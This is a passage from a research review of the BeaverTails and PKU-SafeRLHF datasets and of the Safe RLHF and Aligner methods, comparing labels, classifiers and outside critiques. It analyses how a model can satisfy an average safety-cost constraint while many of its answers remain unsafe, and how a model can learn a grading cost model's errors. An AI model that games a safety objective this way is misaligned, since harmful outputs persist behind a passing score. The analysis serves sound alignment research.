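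Researchers can also combine the copies to get more reliable labels. If each label is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of three labels is right about 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because people tend to get the same hard cases wrong. This isn't possible with BeaverTails-30k, because only one crowdworker labelled each pair.

### Whose standard the labels follow

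High agreement shows that annotators applied the same standard, but not that other people would accept it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which could narrow the range of preferences in the data. They planned to recruit more widely through the international freelance platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork. For PKU-SafeRLHF, however, they used a smaller team of 28 full-time annotators and again compared wages with the minimum wage in Beijing.

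The annotator instructions include some choices that other developers might not make. The BeaverTails guide puts encouragement to join demonstrations in the category for violence and incitement. It treats strong opinions on political questions as unsafe and says answers should be neutral. False statements count as unsafe only if they concern personal safety, law or morality, so an answer that confuses the events of 6 January 2021 with a Ukrainian election counts as safe. The PKU-SafeRLHF guide classes "discussing private reactionary topics" as a minor harm to national security, and organised but unauthorised protests as a moderate harm to public order. These choices don't show up in agreement rates, because every annotator learned the same rules.

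The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF also partly reflect GPT-4's judgement. Ji and colleagues found that human annotators remained inconsistent even after a lot of training, so they had GPT-4 assess each QA pair first. Annotators saw its recommended labels and reasoning before they decided. GPT-4 also did the first quality inspection, on 20% of the labelled data, and sent back any batch with a pass rate below 80%. Human inspectors and researchers then checked smaller samples, with a threshold of 85%.

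This arrangement rewards annotators for accepting GPT-4's suggestions, because GPT-4 is also the first to grade their work. Ji and colleagues write that joint annotation greatly improved consistency, but their agreement figures aren't enough to confirm this. GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers 82.3% of the time and with researchers 86.2%, while crowdworkers and researchers agreed 83.8%. They don't report how often two crowdworkers agreed, which is the figure needed for a comparison with BeaverTails. It is also unclear how often annotators overruled GPT-4, so it's safest to treat the labels as human-reviewed rather than as independent human judgments.

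Developers with different standards sometimes replace the labels, as the CourtGuard researchers did for part of BeaverTails. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) went further in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, relabelling both BeaverTails and SafeRLHF with Granite Guardian, IBM's moderation classifier. They did so because they needed labels for six types of harm, including profanity, social bias and violence, and their criteria differed from those in the two datasets. Their system detects which type of harm an answer contains and passes the answer to a small add-on model that corrects that type.

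They still relied on the original safety labels to pair unsafe answers with corrections. For BeaverTails, they matched every unsafe answer with every safe answer to the same prompt, using the unsafe answer as the text to correct and the safe one as the correction. For SafeRLHF, they kept only the pairs with one answer of each kind. An unsafe answer mislabeled as safe could therefore become an example of a good correction, and in BeaverTails it could do so several times if the prompt had several unsafe answers. New harm categories don't remove these errors unless someone also rechecks the corrections.

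### Newer models and other classifiers

Both datasets consist of single exchanges, and Dai lists the lack of longer conversations among the limitations of Safe RLHF. The labels therefore don't cover conversations in which a user approaches a harmful request gradually, over several harmless-looking messages. The BeaverTails exchanges are also short. Prompts average 13.6 words, and the answers in BeaverTails-30k average 61.

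PKU-SafeRLHF improves on some of this. Its prompts average 28.1 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 18.5 in BeaverTails, and Ji and colleagues found 32% fewer garbled or unclear answers. But all its answers still come from 7- and 8-billion-parameter Alpaca models, which the group chose so that university labs could afford to train them. That suits research on training methods, but it leaves out the long, fluent and partly compliant answers that a stronger model might give.

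The group's own experiments suggest that BeaverTails carries over imperfectly even within the Llama family. Training on it improved harmlessness much less in the Llama 2 version of Alpaca than in the original Alpaca-7B, with the Llama 3 version in between. The Llama 3 version won 77.1% of harmlessness comparisons with its starting point after training on BeaverTails, and 92.5% after training on separate rankings from PKU-SafeRLHF. In direct comparisons of harmlessness, the models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat those trained on BeaverTails 86.5% to 92.3% of the time.

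Better labels are only one possible reason. PKU-SafeRLHF includes answers from all three models that the group trained, whereas the BeaverTails-30k answers all came from the oldest. Preference data tends to work best when it shows a model the kinds of mistakes it makes. The drop is also not steady, since the Llama 3 version did better than the Llama 2 version. The results do show that success with Alpaca-7B is a poor guide to how much BeaverTails will help another model.

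Judging other models' answers seems easier than training other models. Ji and colleagues gave 140 hostile prompts to Alpaca-7B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. Human annotators, GPT-4 and a classifier trained on BeaverTails judged the answers. The three disagreed less about Vicuna and GPT-3.5 than about the two Alpaca models, but Vicuna and GPT-3.5 gave mostly safe answers, which all three recognised easily. GPT-4 also matched the human verdicts more closely than the BeaverTails classifier did.

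For PKU-SafeRLHF, the group compared its own moderation classifier with four from other companies:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Unsafe pairs caught | Safe pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-Alignment's classifier | 93% | 94% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 88% | 87% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 78% | 59% | 5.5% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 53% | 11% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 53% | 5% | 0.2% |

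PKU-Alignment's classifier had the advantage of training on labels made under the same rules as the test labels. Llama Guard 2's 88% is arguably more informative, because it comes from an outside classifier and is about as high as the best agreement between any two groups in the annotation project (88.2%, between the project manager and the researchers). This is good evidence that the basic distinction between safe and unsafe is not peculiar to PKU-Alignment. The five-point gap between the two classifiers may therefore reflect the training advantage rather than a better ability to tell safe from unsafe.

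The Google and OpenAI tools score low mostly because their definition of harm is different. Perspective is built to detect toxic language, so it tends to miss polite instructions for a crime. In the earlier test with 140 prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged none of the Alpaca models' answers about terrorism, privacy violations or drugs and weapons, although all three judges agreed that at least half of those answers were harmful.

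All these classifier results concern answers from 2024 or earlier. The Qwen team's set of newly labelled answers from reasoning models is a better choice for testing a classifier on current systems.

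## Do Safe RLHF and Aligner hold up when others test them?

Outside researchers have tested Safe RLHF mostly to improve on it. They trained new models with it or compared their own methods with the Beaver models that PKU-Alignment released. In the tests that report results for the model before training, Safe RLHF made it much safer, and the researchers' own method did better still. Much of the criticism is that Safe RLHF requires answers to be safe only on average.

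### The group's case for the cost model

The cost model both ranks answers by harm and separates safe from unsafe. To test whether the ranking matters, Dai and colleagues used the raw scores of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model's gain in harmlessness over Alpaca-7B was much smaller than with the full cost model. A classifier only has to separate safe answers from unsafe ones, so its scores may not reliably show which of two unsafe answers is worse.

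Without a meaningful zero, the Lagrange multiplier has no threshold to adjust against, and the method reduces to a fixed weight on cost, which did worse at all seven settings the group tried. Both comparisons support the design, but the group ran them itself, with one starting model and GPT-4 as the judge.

The cost model's ranking accuracy stayed between 74% and 76% in all three rounds. Its accuracy on safety labels fell to about 85% after the first round, so it disagreed with about one label in seven, though some of those labels were probably wrong. A "unified" cost model, which the group trained on balanced data from all rounds and used only for evaluation, scored 85.83% on safety labels and 70.44% on rankings.

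The third-round figure may be weaker than it looks. By then, about 88.5% of the answers in the group's preference pairs were safe. If the test data had the same mix, a model that labeled every answer safe would have scored higher than the cost model.

### A safe average can hide unsafe answers

Dai and colleagues started by requiring every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They relaxed this to a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee safety for every possible answer. The average cost has the same form as the reward objective, so one algorithm can handle both.

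Suppose a model gives ten answers, eight with a cost of −3 and two with a cost of +8. The average cost is (−24 + 16)/10 = −0.8, which passes when the margin d is zero, even though a fifth of the answers are unsafe. If only positive costs count, the average is 16/10 = 1.6 and the set fails.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. It also affects what the model learns, because Safe RLHF multiplies every cost by the same λ. Lowering a safe answer's cost from −3 to −4 is therefore rewarded as much as lowering an unsafe answer's cost from +1 to 0. A model can meet the constraint by making its refusals even more cautious without changing its harmful answers.

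A larger margin helps but doesn't remove the problem. With d = 3, the ten answers above fail, since −0.8 + 3 is above zero. But if the eight safe answers each had a cost of −7, the average would be −4 and the set would pass with the same two unsafe answers. Even if no answer could have a cost below −10, a margin of 3 would guarantee only that more than 30% of answers were safe.

Beaver-v3 did far better than that worst case: 2.45% of its answers to the group's own prompts were harmful. From the second round on, the group added a small penalty on the square of each score when training the cost model. It said this was to make training more stable, but discouraging extreme scores should also limit how much a very safe answer can offset harmful ones.

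### Counting only the unsafe answers

Peng and colleagues replace the cost C in the penalty with max(C, 0). Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), splits each training batch by the sign of the cost. It trains the model for helpfulness on every answer and adds the cost penalty only for unsafe ones. The penalty weight λ rises whenever a batch contains unsafe answers, up to a limit, and never falls.

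They tested the objection by choosing prompts on which Alpaca-7B was already safe on average, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Averaged over five runs, about a third of each batch of 128 answers was still unsafe by the end of training with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few answers with RePO.

For the main comparison, they used the released Beaver-v1.0 as the Alpaca-7B baseline and reran Safe RLHF themselves on Llama-3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model:

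| Model | Average cost | Change in reward | Safe according to the Beaver cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | – | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| + Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1.0) | −12.50 | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| + RePO | −13.85 | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.51 | – | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| + Safe RLHF (rerun) | −6.92 | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| + RePO | −12.43 | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

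The average costs are the best evidence that answers with negative costs offset those with positive costs in practice. The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF averaged −6.92, which would meet the constraint even with a margin of 6, yet 23% of its answers had a positive cost. Beaver-v1.0 averaged −12.50, and 9% of its answers had a positive cost.

The size of RePO's advantage is less certain. The comparison uses Beaver-v1.0, which comes from the group's first round, before red-teaming and the stricter margin, and leaves out the group's best model, Beaver-v3. Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as an isolated test of the max(C, 0) change, but in the Llama runs they also gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times higher than Safe RLHF's and scaled its reward differently.

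RePO also relies heavily on the cost model's zero point. Once an answer's cost is below zero, say −0.1, RePO doesn't reward lowering it further, so if the cost model has scored that answer slightly wrong, training won't correct the mistake.

### Checking the average on new prompts

A different worry is that the average cost seen in training may be too optimistic. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore add a final exam. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, and then calculates an upper bound on the average cost for the unseen prompts:

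upper bound = sample average + t·s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of answers and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above zero, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With a 90% confidence level, it should return a model that breaks the constraint at most 10% of the time.

This guarantee still applies to the average cost. The ten answers from the earlier example would fail, with an upper bound of about +1.2, because the sample is too small to give confidence in the average. A thousand answers in the same proportions would pass, with a bound of about −0.6, even though 200 of them would be unsafe. The pessimistic constraint penalises variation in the costs, which indirectly discourages such mixtures of safe and unsafe answers.

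A more basic problem is that Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on PKU-Alignment's preference data but left out the sign terms, so nothing in their loss sets zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Their figures of 97% to 99% "safe" answers, and the guarantee itself, therefore depend on a threshold that has no fixed meaning.

The GPT-4 comparisons don't depend on that threshold. Chittepu and colleagues reran Safe RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the Llama-3.2-3B versions on 100 new prompts. Safe RLHF beat the starting model 77 to 6 on harmlessness and 76 to 16 on helpfulness, with the rest tied. This is good outside evidence that the basic method works on a model the group never used, although Peng and colleagues found a small loss of reward when they reran it on the same base model.

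HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness. The harmlessness lead is small enough that chance could plausibly explain it.

Chittepu and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B and saw no failures. That is just enough to support the promise, because 30 straight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%. In a separate test, which they ran once, they made the cost limits progressively stricter. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12.

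### Is the cost model itself at fault?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025; revised June 2026) criticises both Safe RLHF's cost model and its multiplier. It argues that the cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer says it can't realistically be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model gave this harmless answer a score of 0.80, where any score above zero means unsafe.

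Pandit and colleagues also argue that rankings can overwhelm safety labels, but they misdescribe the loss that Dai and colleagues published. They reason that five answers to a prompt give ten pairs to rank but only five labels, so a safe answer that is often ranked below even safer ones could end up with a positive cost. In the published loss, every pair adds two label terms and one ranking term, so the labels gain weight as fast as the rankings do. In Pandit and colleagues' example, where the safer answer has a cost of −0.9, equal weights would give the other safe answer a cost of −0.45, which still counts as safe.

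In a second calculation, their paper puts the safe answer where the published loss formula has the more harmful one. It therefore reports a loss of 12.2 for a correctly ordered pair, when the correct value is about 0.44.

The keyword criticism has more evidence behind it, but some of the numbers are hard to believe. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was therefore 57.8%, compared with at least 84.5% in every round of PKU-Alignment's own tests. Peng and colleagues trained another cost model on PKU-Alignment's data, starting from Llama-3.2-3B, and got 85.99% accuracy. A misplaced cutoff could produce the pattern Pandit and colleagues found, so their result needs checking before anyone treats it as a property of the cost model.

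The proposed replacement scored 97.0% on the same examples, which is a little suspicious given the error rates that outside auditors found in the group's labels.

Their method, CS-RLHF, uses a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples as the cost model. It also replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

average reward − λ·max(average cost − limit, 0).

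Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the best solution's constraint violation below any chosen size. They acknowledge that the constraint still applies to the average cost rather than to each answer. Low-cost answers can therefore offset high-cost ones, though only to a limited extent because costs lie between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.5, for example, eight answers that score 0.1 and two that score 0.9 pass because their average is 0.26.

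The fixed penalty also still has to be tuned by experiment. When λ was 30, every answer fell in the safe region, but many became less helpful.

Their most useful experiment separates the two changes. They trained a model for each combination of cost model and training objective, and human evaluators judged the answers:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
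| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the cost model alone helped more than changing the objective alone, which suggests better harm scores matter at least as much as better constraints. But the test prompts came from the same curated collection as the new cost model's training data. The new cost model also started from Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained for safety, while the original cost model started from the first LLaMA.

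On a larger set of 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF in 59.5% of harmlessness comparisons and 54.4% of helpfulness comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. These gains are much smaller than the table suggests.

### Training without separate scoring models

Training without scoring models is one way to avoid any errors they introduce. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) introduces PreSa, which learns directly from preferences and safety labels. It still has to solve a constrained optimisation problem, and it depends heavily on the quality and quantity of the data. The paper's noise tests flip some of the labels or preferences and compare control agents trained on synthetic feedback, so they give little evidence about whether PreSa would beat Safe RLHF for a chatbot.

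*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier Safe RLHF methods had only experimental support. It treats a conversation as an open-ended series of exchanges and proves that two algorithms without a fitted reward model converge to the best solution at a known rate. The proof doesn't answer the compensation objection, because the paper uses the standard constrained framework, which limits expected cost.

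### Who judged the results

Several of these comparisons use the same cost model to train a system and to grade it. A language model can learn the cost model's mistakes during training, and the same cost model will then score those mistakes as successes.

| Study | Safe RLHF baseline | Scorer used in both training and grading | Other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Alpaca-7B | Released Beaver-v1.0 | Beaver cost model | GPT-4o |
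| Peng and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | Rerun | Beaver cost model | GPT-4o |
| Chittepu and colleagues, three small models | Rerun | Their own cost model | GPT-4, for Llama-3.2-3B |
| Pandit and colleagues, four combinations | Trained for the experiment | None | Human evaluators |

Peng and colleagues also tested SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate DPO stages, and the results suggest that rankings can depend on the judge. On Alpaca-7B, the Beaver cost model rated 90.58% of Safe RLHF's answers safe and 80.72% of SACPO's. With GPT-4o as the judge, the order reversed, at 51.16% for Safe RLHF and 59.50% for SACPO. The two judges were used on different prompts, so the reversal doesn't prove that training against the cost model inflated Safe RLHF's score. RePO ranked first with both judges, which makes its lead more credible than a result from the cost model alone.

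### Aligner

Almost all the evidence for Aligner, PKU-Alignment's answer-correcting model, comes from PKU-Alignment itself. Ji and colleagues report average gains of 68.9% in helpfulness and 22.8% in harmlessness across the 11 models whose answers Aligner corrected. These figures are net win rates. A judge compares each original answer with the corrected one, and the score is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons, including ties.

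With no ties, a gain of 68.9% would mean the corrected answer won about 84% of the time and lost about 16%. A gain of 22.8% could mean 61% wins and 39% losses, or 25% wins, 2% losses and 73% ties. It doesn't mean harmful answers fell by 22.8%, and it doesn't show how many remained.

GPT-4 is also not an ideal judge of Aligner because it wrote some of the corrections that Aligner was trained on. Aligner may have picked up traits that GPT-4 rates highly, such as a certain tone or level of detail, whether or not users care about them. The group's human evaluations partly address this problem, but they aren't independent either.

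Aligner's gain was more modest on AlpacaEval, a public benchmark of 805 instructions. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is adjusted so that longer answers don't win just for being long. Adding Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. It is impressive that a much smaller model could improve GPT-4 Turbo's answers at all, but 3.3 points is a small gain, the judge is related to GPT-4 Turbo, and AlpacaEval mainly measures helpfulness.

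No outside team appears to have published a full replication of Aligner. The closest is *Aligners*, a separate 2024 project that also trains correcting models that can work with different language models. It supports the general idea, as does the system that Campbell and colleagues built in 2026 with a small corrector for each type of harm, but neither project tested Aligner itself or its reported gains. The later Stream Aligner, which corrects an answer sentence by sentence as the upstream model writes it, comes from Yang's own group.
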